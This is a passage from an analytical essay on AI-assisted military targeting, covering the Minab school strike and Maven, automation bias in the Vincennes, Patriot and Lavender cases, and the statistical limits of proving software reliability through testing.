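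The evidence about Maven is somewhat better. Officials involved in the inquiry told reporters that staff loaded the site into Maven with its old classification, and that it appeared among the recommended targets for the first day. They also said some Centcom staff relied on Maven too much and expected it to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence. It is unclear why they expected this. Palantir says that it is not responsible for the underlying data and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. Both accounts could be true, because software can meet its contract requirements while its users rely on a function it does not have.

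### Would a person have made the same mistake?

Sources quoted in Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* hold people responsible. The argument is that the database entry was wrong years before the war, so any planner who read it would have seen the site listed as a naval facility, with or without Maven. This assumes the planner checked only the database.

But planners could have checked other sources. *US strike likely hit a school in Iran due to outdated intelligence*, a CNN report carried by KSL, describes satellite images up to December 2025 that would have shown the school. The school had also had a web presence for years. Staff needed time to find this information. In earlier wars they spent hours preparing a list of proposed targets, but before the attack on Iran, Maven reduced much of that work to minutes.

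A faster tempo requires more people to review targets. If a reviewer needed ten minutes to compare one target with current imagery and public maps, a thousand targets would take 167 hours. Ten people could finish in about 17 hours each, but one person would need a week of round-the-clock work. Centcom's team for preventing civilian harm had shrunk from ten people to one, although ProPublica reports that the command refilled a handful of the posts for the Iran campaign. Nobody on the team reviewed the school. Such reviews had become routine but were not mandatory, and officials are unsure whether one would have caught the error.

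More time would not have guaranteed a correction. Several people reviewed the building between 2019 and the war, presumably without having to get through a thousand other targets the same day, and the entry stayed uncorrected. Centcom also vetted targets before the campaign, so the vetting either did not cover this building or missed the change.

Faster software can also give staff more chances to notice an error. After the strike, Palantir added a function to Maven that rechecks the intelligence behind a target for inconsistencies, and a person familiar with the work said it had already caught some. An automatic comparison with Google Maps might have flagged the school for a person to check. The existing alerts had correctly marked the data as old, but hurried commanders bypassed them.

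Speed therefore does most harm when commanders use the time they save to add targets instead of checks. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, says in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) that armed forces currently use these systems mainly to generate as many high-value targets as possible. If so, the claim that a person would have erred too is partly right, because the same entry could have misled a person. But it is mostly wrong about the process, because a slower campaign would have left more people free to check other evidence.

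### Why shared data defeats extra checks

Small errors compound in a targeting process as they do in a language model's long tasks. Suppose a strike depends on six steps: taking an image, identifying the object, recording its position, choosing it as a target, assigning a weapon and guiding that weapon. If each step is right 95% of the time, the errors are independent and no step corrects an earlier one, the chance that all six are right is

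0.95⁶ ≈ 0.74.

About one strike in four would contain an error somewhere.

If all six steps draw on one database and go wrong only when it is wrong, they all fail at once in 5% of cases, and their agreement makes a bad entry look like a well-confirmed target. This risk is easy to miss because all six steps are correct the other 95% of the time, which looks like an improvement.

Shared data does the most damage to checks. Let *m* be the chance that one reviewer misses an error, *n* the number of reviewers, and *c* the share of errors that lie in data every reviewer trusts, so that none of them can see those errors. The share of errors that survives is

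*c* + (1 − *c*)*mⁿ*.

Extra reviewers reduce only the second part. The next table starts with 1,000 wrong entries and assumes that each reviewer misses 20% of the errors they can see.

| Reviewers | Errors left if all checks are independent | Errors left if 10% lie in shared data |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 280 |
| 3 | 8 | 107 |
| 5 | fewer than 1 | 100 |

Going from one reviewer to five removes nearly every remaining error when their checks are independent, but the fourth and fifth catch almost no additional errors when all five rely on the same data. In that case, an army would do better to give one reviewer a separate source.

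The American targeting database, MIDB, comes close to this worst case. The Pentagon's targeting doctrine describes it as the national database for both target lists and no-strike lists, which record places forces must not hit. A planner who checked the Minab building against the no-strike list would probably have consulted the same mistaken record again. In June 1980, by contrast, officers could reject a false missile warning partly because their screens showed conflicting information.

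Connecting more systems is only a partial remedy, because links also carry errors. A link between the analyst's tool and MIDB might have delivered the 2019 note to the people who needed it. But Maven combines more than 150 data inputs, and if several of them copy from one old entry, they may look to a commander like independent sources that agree.

### Perrow and Scharre on accidents

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that systems that are both complex and tightly coupled will eventually have serious accidents, however careful their operators are. In a complex system, parts interact in ways that designers did not plan and operators cannot readily see, so small faults can combine into a situation nobody recognises. Tight coupling means that each step follows quickly from the one before, with little slack, so the damage can spread before anyone understands what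 has happened.

Perrow's leading example was the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A relief valve stuck open, but its control panel light went out, because the light showed only whether the valve was receiving power to open. Operators concluded that the valve had closed, misjudged the state of the reactor and cut back the emergency cooling water. Perrow thought extra safety devices could make such systems worse, since every device adds interactions. He also thought organisations could not manage these systems well, because complexity requires operators who are free to improvise, while tight coupling requires strict obedience to procedure.

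Minab fits this theory only in part. The demand for more than 1,000 strikes in a day left little slack. But the weakness was known, since auditors had criticised the database for years and the platform displayed a warning. A commander who bypasses a warning to save time makes an ordinary mistake, which better management could prevent.

Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger and Pentagon official, applied Perrow's theory to weapons in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (2016). He allowed that an autonomous weapon might make fewer mistakes than a person. He was more concerned about how much harm it could do before someone regained control. A soldier who misidentifies a vehicle usually causes one wrong attack, and the next soldier may judge differently. Autonomous weapons with the same software could all make the same mistake, repeatedly. In rough terms,

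wrong attacks = weapons with the fault × attacks per hour × hours until someone stops them.

If fifty weapons each made two wrong attacks an hour, they would make 100 in the first hour. Scharre therefore wanted people to stay involved so they could notice a failure and stop it, even where the machine was more accurate than people on average.

His argument is mostly theoretical, because no fleet of autonomous weapons is publicly known to have failed in this way. It also depends on people judging separately from the machine. Maven is not an autonomous weapon, and people approved the strikes on Iran. But if officers approve hundreds of targets from one database in a day, their approval may do little to limit the damage from a fault in that database.

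### The case for disciplined organisations

Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, reached a more hopeful conclusion by studying organisations that run dangerous systems and seldom fail. *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* (Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts, 1987) describes flight operations on American aircraft carriers. Several people watch each landing, even a junior sailor who sees a hazard can halt operations, and at busy moments decisions pass to whoever knows most about the problem, regardless of rank. The US Navy's submarine safety programme is another favourable case. The Navy created it after losing the Thresher in 1963, and has not lost a submarine that the programme certified.

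In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), Scott Sagan compared the two theories against the history of American nuclear forces and found more support for Perrow's. During the Cuban missile crisis, for example, radar operators in New Jersey reported a missile launch from Cuba after a test tape and a passing satellite confused them. Nobody fired in response, so an optimist can also cite the episode as evidence that the safeguards worked.

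The hopeful view is convincing for carriers and submarines, but their conditions are unusually good. Carrier crews practise constantly and know within seconds whether a landing succeeded. Staff who plan the first day of a war get no comparable practice and may never learn what was in a building they chose. Minab does not refute the Berkeley researchers, because the command lacked much of what they recommend. It had cut the staff who gave a second opinion. According to Cohen's sources, it also let investigators interview only a handful of officers, although commanders still launching strikes could have used the interviews to avoid similar mistakes.

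### When opposing automated systems meet

There seems to be no public record of two armies' automated systems driving each other into a larger fight. The evidence on this risk comes from commerce, exercises and simulations.

In a simple case from 2011, the biologist Michael Eisen noticed that two sellers on Amazon were asking millions of dollars for a textbook on flies. One seller's program set its price at 0.9983 times the other's, and the other's program set its price at about 1.2706 times the first's, so each round multiplied the price by about 1.27. Starting from $35, the price would reach its peak of about $23.7 million in roughly 57 rounds. Each program followed its rule correctly, and testing either one alone would have found nothing wrong.

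The American stock market provided a costlier example on 6 May 2010. According to the regulators' report that September, a trading firm's program was selling $4.1 billion of futures contracts at a speed based on recent trading volume, regardless of price. Other firms' programs began buying and reselling the contracts among themselves, which raised the volume and made the first program sell faster. Share indexes fell by 5% to 6% within minutes. The futures stopped falling after the Chicago exchange's software paused trading for five seconds, and prices soon recovered.

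These cases show that programs working correctly can react to one another faster than people can intervene. They are weaker evidence of how often this would happen in war, where weapons are slower than trades and commanders expect an enemy to react. An exchange can halt every trader at once and cancel mistaken trades, but no authority can halt two armies at once or undo their mistaken attacks.

There is less evidence from military settings. *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), by Wong and colleagues at the RAND Corporation, describes a wargame in which the speed of autonomous systems led to escalation that the players had not intended. A single game can show that such escalation is possible, but not how likely it is. The growing harm in Drinkall's simulations is also evidence of escalation, but one model commanded all six countries, and rival armies would probably use different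 systems. Different systems might restrain each other, or they might interact in a way that neither side had tested, as the booksellers' programs did.

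## Whether people catch the machine's errors

Armed forces usually answer doubts about a machine's reliability by promising that a person will check its output. Witnesses told a congressional hearing on 16 September 2026 that a person's approval may not amount to control over a decision shaped by AI, according to *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026). The Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) lists five expert witnesses from human rights groups, research institutes and a university, and none representing the Pentagon or its suppliers. Their warning is plausible, but such testimony can't establish how often human review fails.

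### What a useful review needs

Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), a briefing for United Nations talks, argues that real judgement requires training, information, time and procedures. A reviewer with ten seconds can see whether a recommendation looks normal, but has no time to look anything up. Even with an hour, he can do little more if he has only the machine's own screen, because everything he could check the recommendation against comes from the same machine. He also needs enough skill to recognise a wrong output, and the authority to refuse it without first proving that the machine is wrong.

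The law of war requires attackers to take feasible precautions, and Human Rights Watch argues that an army that chose a faster method should not be able to claim it had no time for them.

Reviewers can also reject good advice. Suppose a system recommends 1,000 targets, of which 100 are wrong. A reviewer rejects 60 of the wrong ones but also 90 of the 900 correct ones. He approves the remaining 850, of which 40 are wrong, so the error rate falls from 10% to just under 5%. Psychologists call the habit of rejecting good machine advice algorithm aversion. It is the opposite of automation bias, and a commander who trains staff to avoid one may push them towards the other.

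Sometimes a person makes the result worse. Kahn (2025), in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, cites the F/A-18 fighter, whose computer controls the aircraft during a catapult launch from a carrier. The Navy's manual tells pilots to "remain out of the loop", because manual corrections make a crash more likely. Kahn, a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, concludes that putting a person in front of a machine gives a false sense of security. But a catapult launch is short and nearly the same every time, unlike most decisions about targets.

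### The USS Vincennes, 1988

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iran's air force also used. About seven minutes later the cruiser fired two missiles at the airliner and killed all 290 people on board. The crew believed they were shooting at an Iranian F-14 fighter diving towards them.

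According to the Navy's investigation, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, the ship's Aegis combat system recorded an aircraft climbing steadily inside a commercial air corridor and transmitting a civilian code, but some of the crew reported that it was descending and gaining speed. One operator also reported a military code associated with Iranian F-14s. The investigators thought he had left his equipment pointed at the airport, where it could have picked up a military aircraft on the ground.

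Once the crew had heard "F-14", they fitted later information to it, which the investigators called "scenario fulfillment". Captain Will Rogers had less than four minutes between learning of a possible threat and deciding to fire, while his ship was manoeuvring hard in a gun battle and the aircraft was not answering radio warnings. An officer called out that it might be a commercial flight, and Rogers acknowledged him, but he kept receiving reports of a descending fighter. The captain of a nearby frigate, USS Sides, was following the same aircraft and judged it not to be a threat.

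*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) goes a little too far when it cites the case as one of algorithm aversion, in which Aegis correctly identified an airliner and the crew rejected its answer. The data fitted an airliner, but people had to draw that conclusion, and a military aircraft can transmit a civilian code. Most of the crew probably never knew they were contradicting the system, because they were acting on what colleagues told them it showed.

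The design of the displays contributed to the error. The large screens in the control room did not show altitude, so an operator had to read successive numbers from a small display and work out whether the aircraft was climbing. This made a misreading more likely under pressure, even though the system held the right data. Fogarty's team found that Aegis had performed as designed, but recommended showing altitude on the large screens.

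### The Patriot shootdowns, 2003

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot crews believed the system when it was wrong. On 23 March a Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado returning from a mission and killed both airmen. On 2 April Patriot missiles hit a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot. Between the two accidents, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16, whose pilot fired at the radar and damaged it.

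Britain's Ministry of Defence published its inquiry into the Tornado shootdown in 2004. The Patriot's software had classified the descending aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. Its criteria were broad because they covered such missiles from around the world, not just those Iraq might have had. The Tornado's identification transponder, which should have marked it as friendly, was probably not working. The battery was waiting for some of its communications equipment and could not easily consult anyone with a wider picture. The crew had about a minute to decide and fired to protect themselves, as their rules allowed. According to the inquiry, the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed if the crew had waited.

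*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) describes the two fatal Patriot accidents as a cascade of human and machine failures, in which an automated aid made the initial error and established practice favoured the automatic settings. The Defense Science Board reached a similar view in its 2005 summary report on the Patriot.

- The electronic system for identifying friendly aircraft performed very poorly. Exercises had exposed the weakness before the war, and the board was puzzled that nobody had pushed through a fix.
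- Patriot batteries were poorly connected to other sensors and headquarters, so a crew could be very much alone with its own screen.
- The Patriot's way of operating was largely automatic, and the Army had trained operators to trust the software. This suited a heavy missile attack, in which people would be too slow, but not the war the crews were in.

Iraq fired few ballistic missiles at places the Patriots defended, and the board credited the batteries with engaging nine. Coalition aircraft meanwhile flew about 41,000 sorties. About 60 Patriot units were deployed, and the board estimated that their radars had millions of opportunities to observe a friendly aircraft. If units wrongly attacked at one opportunity in a million, three million opportunities would produce about three attacks on friendly aircraft. This is the base-rate problem again, and a crew that had trained mainly against simulated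 missiles would have had a poor idea of how rare real ones were.

The board wanted operators to have more oversight and control of the Patriot's major actions. That would help only if they also had better information. The crew that shot down the Tornado had to decide whether to fire, but nearly everything they knew about the aircraft came from the system that had misclassified it. A working transponder or a link to another radar would probably have done more to protect the two airmen than an extra confirmation step.

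The effect of an operator's inattention also depends on the form of control. In some modes a Patriot fires only when an operator approves, and in its automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. An operator who isn't paying attention therefore lets an attack go ahead in automatic mode, but fails to fire in the modes that require approval.

### Lavender in Gaza

The most disputed recent case concerns Lavender, an Israeli system that compiled information on people in Gaza. In April 2024, +972 Magazine and its Hebrew-language partner Local Call reported that Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected members of armed groups. Officers reportedly spent about 20 seconds on each name before a strike. According to Human Rights Watch's summary of the report, they often confirmed only that the target was male. One officer described himself as a rubber stamp. The magazine's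 sources said a manual check of several hundred names had found that about 10% of the identifications were wrong.

If these figures are right, roughly 3,700 of the 37,000 names on the list were wrong. At 20 seconds per name, one officer could have reviewed the whole list in about 206 hours, or five working weeks. The check would have caught women whom the system had marked by mistake, but not a male teacher who had inherited a fighter's old telephone. It would have added little independent information, and that information was irrelevant to most of the likely errors, so the error rate after review would still have been close to 10%. The 10% figure also depends on whom the checkers counted as a member of an armed group.

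The evidence is testimony from six Israeli intelligence officers, who spoke anonymously and said they had first-hand knowledge. Nobody outside the army has examined the sample behind the 10% figure. The Israeli military denied using an AI system to identify militants or predict who was one. It said that Lavender was a database for cross-referencing intelligence and that analysts had to examine each target independently. The two accounts of the software overlap, because a database that combines intelligence on individuals can also rank them, but they conflict over what officers did with the results.

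Kahn and colleagues think the claim that officers spent only seconds reviewing each name was probably wrong. Citing a December 2024 Washington Post investigation, they say the use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence that Israeli commanders had chosen to accept. If so, the case would be more about policy than automation bias. An officer who approves a doubtful name because he trusts the computer is making a mistake that better training would help prevent. Training would do little if his superiors have decided that such names are good enough, because he is then following instructions.

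### What experiments have measured

Automation bias can lead a person to follow a wrong recommendation (an error of commission) or to fail to act because the machine gave no alert (an error of omission). In 1999 Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found both errors in a simulated flight task with students. Students with a very reliable but imperfect aid did worse at monitoring than students with no aid. They missed events the aid did not announce, and followed its advice even when other instruments, which they knew to be accurate, contradicted it.

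Horowitz and Kahn ran a much larger experiment in 2022 and published it in a journal in 2024. Its findings on attitudes are dated because it predates the wide use of language models. About 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China, had to decide whether a pictured aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy. They learned three features to look for and practised five times. They then had seven or ten seconds to judge each of ten partly obscured images. In most rounds, they then received advice said to come from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice was right and whether the adviser was described as extensively tested or still in testing.

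Participants changed their answers in 23% of the rounds with advice. Among those who received AI advice, the predicted rate was 20% for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25% for those with a moderate amount, and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as a sign that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI.

The curve is weaker evidence than it looks. Only 25 people answered both knowledge questions correctly, so few participants are at its far end. Half of the advice was meant to be right, so changing an answer was not necessarily an error. Participants also averaged 2.65 correct answers out of five during practice, when guessing would produce 2.5, so they generally had little reason to ignore advice.

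In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. Of the 529 cadets invited, 236 took part. The researchers compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

| | Cadets, 2025 | Public, 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct in practice | 77% | 52% |
| Followed wrong AI advice, as a share of all rounds counted | 3.9% (20 of 516) | 9.0% (143 of 1,592) |
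| Predicted chance of following AI advice when it was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Counted as rejecting correct AI advice | 44.4% | 45.1% |

The third row is the most useful, because only people who receive wrong advice can be misled by it. It misled the cadets about one time in twelve and the public nearly one time in five. The 95% confidence intervals, 4.4% to 12.1% for the cadets and 15.0% to 21.3% for the public, do not overlap.

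The last row seems to overstate algorithm aversion. The paper says the count covers only rounds in which the AI contradicted the participant, but 516 is close to the number of all the easier rounds in which cadets would have received AI advice (236 × 5 × 4/9, or about 524). If the researchers counted all of these rounds, a cadet who was right, saw that the AI agreed and kept his answer would be recorded as rejecting correct advice. The finding that people ignore good advice far more often than they follow bad advice is therefore doubtful. This problem does not affect the finding about wrong advice.

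The reason the cadets did better is less clear. Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and exposure to AI helped. Cadets were also more sceptical of AI. Slightly more of them disagreed than agreed that it is more accurate than people, while the public clearly leaned towards agreeing. But knowledge and experience of AI did not predict whether wrong advice would mislead someone, once the researchers allowed for which group that person belonged to. The groups also answered three years apart, and the cadets all came from one institution. The researchers say they cannot prove that training was the cause.

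The cadets were not experienced officers and were not under fire. The experiment did not measure errors of omission, which matter most for a system that acts unless someone stops it. The cadets looked at a wing and chose between two labels, whereas a staff officer reviewing a fluent ten-page plan has many more places to miss an error.

### Why a thousand documents can be one piece of evidence

When a careful reviewer asks the system for the evidence behind a recommendation, the results can make a wrong target look better supported. Suppose an informant says that a house is a weapons store. An officer writes a report, a weekly summary repeats it, and someone copies the summary into a database. Two other agencies cite the entry, and a language model mentions it in dozens of daily briefings that the headquarters files. A search for evidence about the house could then return 2,000 items, all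 of which depend on what one informant said.

The arithmetic shows how much this matters. Suppose the reviewer thinks beforehand that there is a 10% chance the house is a weapons store, which means odds of 1 to 9. Suppose also that an informant is four times as likely to call it a store if it is one. Then

odds after the evidence = (1/9) × 4ᵏ,

where *k* is the number of independent sources. The number of documents does not appear in the formula.

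| What the search returns | Independent sources | Chance that the house is a weapons store |
|---|---|---|
| 1 report | 1 | 31% |
| 3 reports from separate informants | 3 | 88% |
| 2,000 documents that repeat one informant | 1 | 31% |

A reviewer who treated even three of the 2,000 documents as independent would believe the claim was nearly certain, when it was probably false.

The wording of the request makes this worse, because a search for supporting evidence leaves out contrary evidence such as the photograph of children at the gate. The number of results also depends on how closely the army has been watching the place. A reviewer would learn more by asking where each claim originated, when someone last checked it and what contradicts it. A system can show where a claim originated only if its developers kept a record of that origin through every copy and summary.

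Intelligence staff made this mistake long before language models existed. In 2000 and 2001 the Pentagon's intelligence agency circulated almost 100 reports from an Iraqi informant codenamed Curveball, who claimed that Iraq had mobile biological weapons laboratories. He had invented the story, but American officials relied heavily on it to make the case for the 2003 invasion. Software makes such copying easier and the copies harder to recognise, since a language model can word the same claim differently each time.

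### Training and better displays

Kahn thinks armed forces could become better than companies at managing these risks, because they can control how their people train and work. The West Point result gives this some support. The Patriot accidents show that the content of the training matters, since those crews had plenty of training and had learned to trust the software. John Hawley, an Army psychologist who worked on the Patriot for decades, argued that crews needed to understand the system's weaknesses, and that drills would not teach them this.

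A direct test would be to plant known errors among the recommendations in an exercise and count how many the reviewers catch. Airport X-ray machines already do something similar by adding images of weapons to scans of real bags. Planted errors would also give reviewers a reason to keep looking when the system is usually right. The exercise would also have to count the good recommendations they reject, because otherwise reviewers could score perfectly by rejecting everything.

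Another proposal is to show users how uncertain the machine is. In the experiment by Kahn and colleagues, cadets changed their answers in 8.5% of rounds when the adviser was described as extensively tested, and in 4.6% when it was described as still in testing. Young members of the public barely distinguished between the two. The cadets therefore used information about reliability, but the advice was equally likely to be right in both cases, so the experiment cannot show that doing so improved their decisions. In the field, such information would help only if it were accurate, and the confidence of the Air Force's experimental target-recognition program was not.

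Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, which found that the most effective designs make users think critically and check the output independently. Explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI. Showing the date of the latest photograph beside a target may therefore help more than a paragraph explaining why the model chose that target. At Minab, however, the platform displayed alerts about old data, and commanders disregarded them.

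### Pfaff on fit

Training and displays both aim to help a person judge whether a model is right. Pfaff, who directs a research department at the US Army War College, argues in *From Reliability to Fit* (2026) that this is the wrong aim for many military uses. He accepts reliability as a standard for a model that identifies enemy vehicles, because someone can in principle check the vehicle and retrain the model. But a prediction of what an enemy commander intends can't be checked in advance, and the outcome may not show whether it was right, since a good plan can fail and a bad one can succeed by luck.

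Pfaff would instead ask whether the people, models, data and procedures together fit the situation they are in. He divides fit into three parts. Representational fit means the system detects what matters and presents it in a form people can understand. Inferential fit means people and machines together produce plausible explanations that suit the context and do not rely on accidental correlations. Adaptive fit means decisions come in time and feedback leads the staff to revise their picture of events. Commanders would assess all three repeatedly during an operation and look for signs that the staff's understanding was drifting from reality.

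He also draws on an argument by the philosopher John Zerilli and colleagues that AI can be most dangerous when it is most reliable, because people stop paying attention and lose the skills they would need to take over. There is experimental support for the claim about attention. A review by Lyell and Coiera, which Kahn and colleagues cite, found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate aids than with aids whose accuracy varied. In an invented example, one machine is wrong 10% of the time and alert reviewers catch 80% of its errors, so 2% of its recommendations are still wrong after review. A better machine is wrong only 2% of the time, but its bored reviewers catch just 10% of the errors, which leaves 1.8% wrong and loses nearly all of the improvement.

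Still, the better machine in this example is no more dangerous than the first. Even if reviewers caught none of its errors, 2% of its recommendations would be wrong, the same share as for the first machine after review. Zerilli's stronger claim holds only if something else is also true, for example that the remaining errors do greater harm or that staff cannot manage when the machine breaks down. Pfaff's evidence on lost skills includes an MIT study of people writing essays with an AI assistant, a task very different from the work of a military headquarters.

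Pfaff's argument is conceptual, and he reports no measurements of fit. The best evidence for it comes from two older cases. The Defense Science Board found that the Patriot's displays, software and operating methods were a poor match for the conditions in Iraq, which is close to what Pfaff means by a lack of fit. A more accurate radar would not have corrected this. The Vincennes crew had accurate data, but in a form that did not suit people under attack. Both cases support his view that commanders should judge the whole arrangement. But if the system under test includes its crew, both are also ordinary reliability failures, so testers could measure much of what he wants by counting right and wrong decisions in realistic exercises.

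His comparison with predators, which survive without catching all the prey they chase, exposes a weakness in the proposal. A predator that misses goes hungry and so has a reason to adapt, but when a headquarters chooses the wrong building, other people are harmed and the staff may never find out. Adaptive fit depends on feedback, so it is hardest to achieve where an army cannot or does not investigate what it hit.

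## What testing can establish

If reviewers catch only some of a system's errors, an army needs to know before a war how often the system makes them. Testers estimate this by running trials and counting failures. One failed trial proves that the system can fail in that way. Trials without failures give evidence of how rare failures are, and the strength of that evidence depends mainly on the number of trials.

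### How many clean trials a claim needs

Suppose a system fails each trial with probability *p*, and no trial affects another. It will pass *n* trials in a row with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To claim with confidence *C* that the true failure probability is below *p*, testers need a series so long that a system failing at rate *p* would pass all of it with a probability of at most 1 − *C*:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ ≤ 1 − *C*

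Taking logarithms and dividing by ln(1 − *p*), a negative number that reverses the inequality, gives

*n* ≥ ln(1 − *C*) / ln(1 − *p*).

For 95% confidence and a failure probability of 1%, this is −2.996 / −0.01005, or about 298.1, so testers need 299 trials.

| Failure probability to rule out | Clean trials for 95% confidence | Clean trials for 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 44 |
| 1% | 299 | 459 |
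| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 46,050 |

At 95% confidence, showing that a system fails less than a fraction *p* of the time takes about 3/*p* trials without a failure when *p* is small. Statisticians call this the rule of three. The 95% means that a system that fails 1% of the time or more would get through 299 trials without a failure at most one time in 20. It is not the probability that a system that passed is good, which also depends on how many of the systems the army tests are bad.

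A system that fails on average once in 1,000 trials, a tenth of the failure rate allowed, still has a 26% chance of failing at least once in 299 trials and so failing the test. If testers want to allow one failure, they need 473 trials to support the same claim.

These numbers are manageable for many weapons. An army needs 29 launches without a failure to show that a missile works at least nine times in ten. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) compares eight public sets of harmful prompts that researchers use to check whether a language model refuses. Seven are large enough to rule out a 1% rate of harmful answers, but the largest has 2,100 prompts, so none can rule out 0.1%. A model that answers harmfully once in 1,000 prompts would pass StrongREJECT, a set of 313 prompts, without a failure 73% of the time.

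A test of 2,100 prompts with no bad answers rules out failure rates above 0.14%, or about one in 700. If that rate applied to ordinary staff work, a headquarters sending the model 10,000 requests a day could still receive 14 bad answers daily.

### One failure in a billion hours

For equipment that runs continuously, engineers usually state the requirement per hour. Designers of aircraft controls and similar systems may aim for no more than one failure in a billion hours. By the rule of three, testers would need three billion failure-free hours to show this with 95% confidence, or about 340,000 years on one machine. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) gives the same figure of three billion for separate runs of a program.

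Much weaker requirements are also impractical to verify by testing. A government would need 300 years of operation without a false alarm to show that its warning system falsely reports an attack less than once a century.

*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a 1993 paper by NASA researchers Butler and Finelli, examines whether any statistical method could avoid these numbers. It first explains why a program has a failure probability at all. Software doesn't wear out, and a given input in a given state produces either a right or a wrong answer. Failures look random because inputs arrive from the outside world in an unpredictable order.

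They then considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight, or about one failure every ten billion hours. The table shows how long testers would wait, on average, to see one failure.

| Copies on test | Expected wait |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1,141,550 years |
| 10 | 114,155 years |
| 100 | 11,415 years |
| 10,000 | 114 years |

According to Butler and Finelli, such systems are so expensive that testers can rarely run more than ten copies. A single failure would also give only a very rough estimate of the failure rate, so a proper test would take even longer.

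Testers could measure how fast a program improves as they fix its faults and project the trend forward, but reaching the required level would still take too long. Butler and Finelli tried this with published data on six programs. In one of them, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% after the first repair to less than 0.1% after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would reach the required level after 23 repairs, but finding the last fault alone would take 340,000 years. Across the six programs, that time ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years. The calculation also assumes that the trend holds far beyond the range of the available data.

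Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini, of City University in London, reached a similar limit in the same year in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. They asked what a clean record predicts. If an observer at first considers every failure rate equally plausible and then sees *T* hours without a failure, the chance of another *t* clean hours is

*T* / (*T* + *t*).

When *t* equals *T*, this probability is one half, so 1,000 hours without failure justify only 50% confidence that the next 1,000 will also be failure-free. To justify 99% confidence that it will run through a 30-day crisis without failure, a system would need about 71,000 failure-free hours, or eight years, in similar conditions.

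Neither paper rules out software this reliable. A program may have no faults, but testing alone cannot distinguish it from one that fails once in a million hours. In *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, Littlewood calls the reliability levels that can be claimed with scientific justification "relatively modest".

There are exceptions, such as a program that receives one input a day. If testers can run each input in a tenth of a second, it would take them about 16 months to test whether the program meets even Butler and Finelli's requirement. But systems that receive inputs less often usually take longer to process each one, and someone must also decide whether each answer is right. Ashmore (2014), who worked at the British defence ministry's research laboratory, argues in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that engineers can quantify software reliability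 in at least one meaningful case. Ashmore thought this was unlikely to be practical in every case.

### What earlier evidence and backups add

Testers seldom start from complete ignorance. Suppose that experts who have studied a program's design think there is a 90% chance that it has no serious fault, and a 10% chance that it has one that would cause a failure in 1% of trials. After 299 clean trials, the chance that the fault exists is

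(0.10 × 0.99²⁹⁹) / (0.90 + 0.10 × 0.99²⁹⁹) ≈ 0.5%.

If the suspected fault would cause a failure only once in a million trials, the same 299 clean trials leave the probability that the fault exists at almost exactly 10%. Earlier evidence therefore matters most for rare failures, where a test cannot correct expert estimates that were too optimistic.

A proof about part of a program can also reduce the testing needed. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* separates the inputs on which a proof rules out failure from the rest. If the rest make up a millionth of the inputs the program will receive in use, testers can meet a one-in-a-billion failure target by showing that the program fails on fewer than one in 1,000 of them. That takes 2,995 trials instead of three billion, if the estimate of a millionth is right.

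Backups are a more common way to make a system reliable, but they do less to demonstrate it. Suppose three teams each write their own version of a program, and the system takes a majority vote. If each version fails on one run in a million and the failures are independent, two or more fail together on about

3 × (10⁻⁶)² = 3 × 10⁻¹² of runs.

If failures are independent, a system that runs once a second has about a one-in-100-million chance of failing in an hour. Butler and Finelli calculate that without independence the chance could be anywhere from zero to about 1%.

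The evidence indicates that separately written versions of a program do not fail independently. In an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, different programmers wrote 27 versions of one program, and the researchers tested them on a million inputs. The versions failed on 0.07% of inputs on average, but they failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Later experiments had similar results. Separate teams presumably find the same parts of a problem difficult.

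Testing cannot settle the matter for more reliable versions either. Suppose each version fails once in 10,000 hours and two fail together once in 100,000 hours. A year of testing would probably show no joint failure. If the testers then assumed that the versions fail independently, they would claim a failure rate about 1/300 of the true one. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026), a paper on testing AI agents, states the general limit that if a system fails only when every component fails, and the failures may be linked in any way, tests of the components support no stronger claim than tests of the whole system.

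Backup versions improve many systems, because voting among them removes errors that only one version makes. But a developer who multiplies their small failure probabilities needs separate evidence that the failures are independent.

### When an enemy chooses the inputs

The trial formula assumes that trials resemble real use. The Patriot at Dhahran shows that this assumption can fail badly even without enemy interference. A thousand four-hour trials without a failure would have put the chance of failure in a four-hour run below 0.3%, but would not have revealed that the radar would lose its targets after 20 hours.

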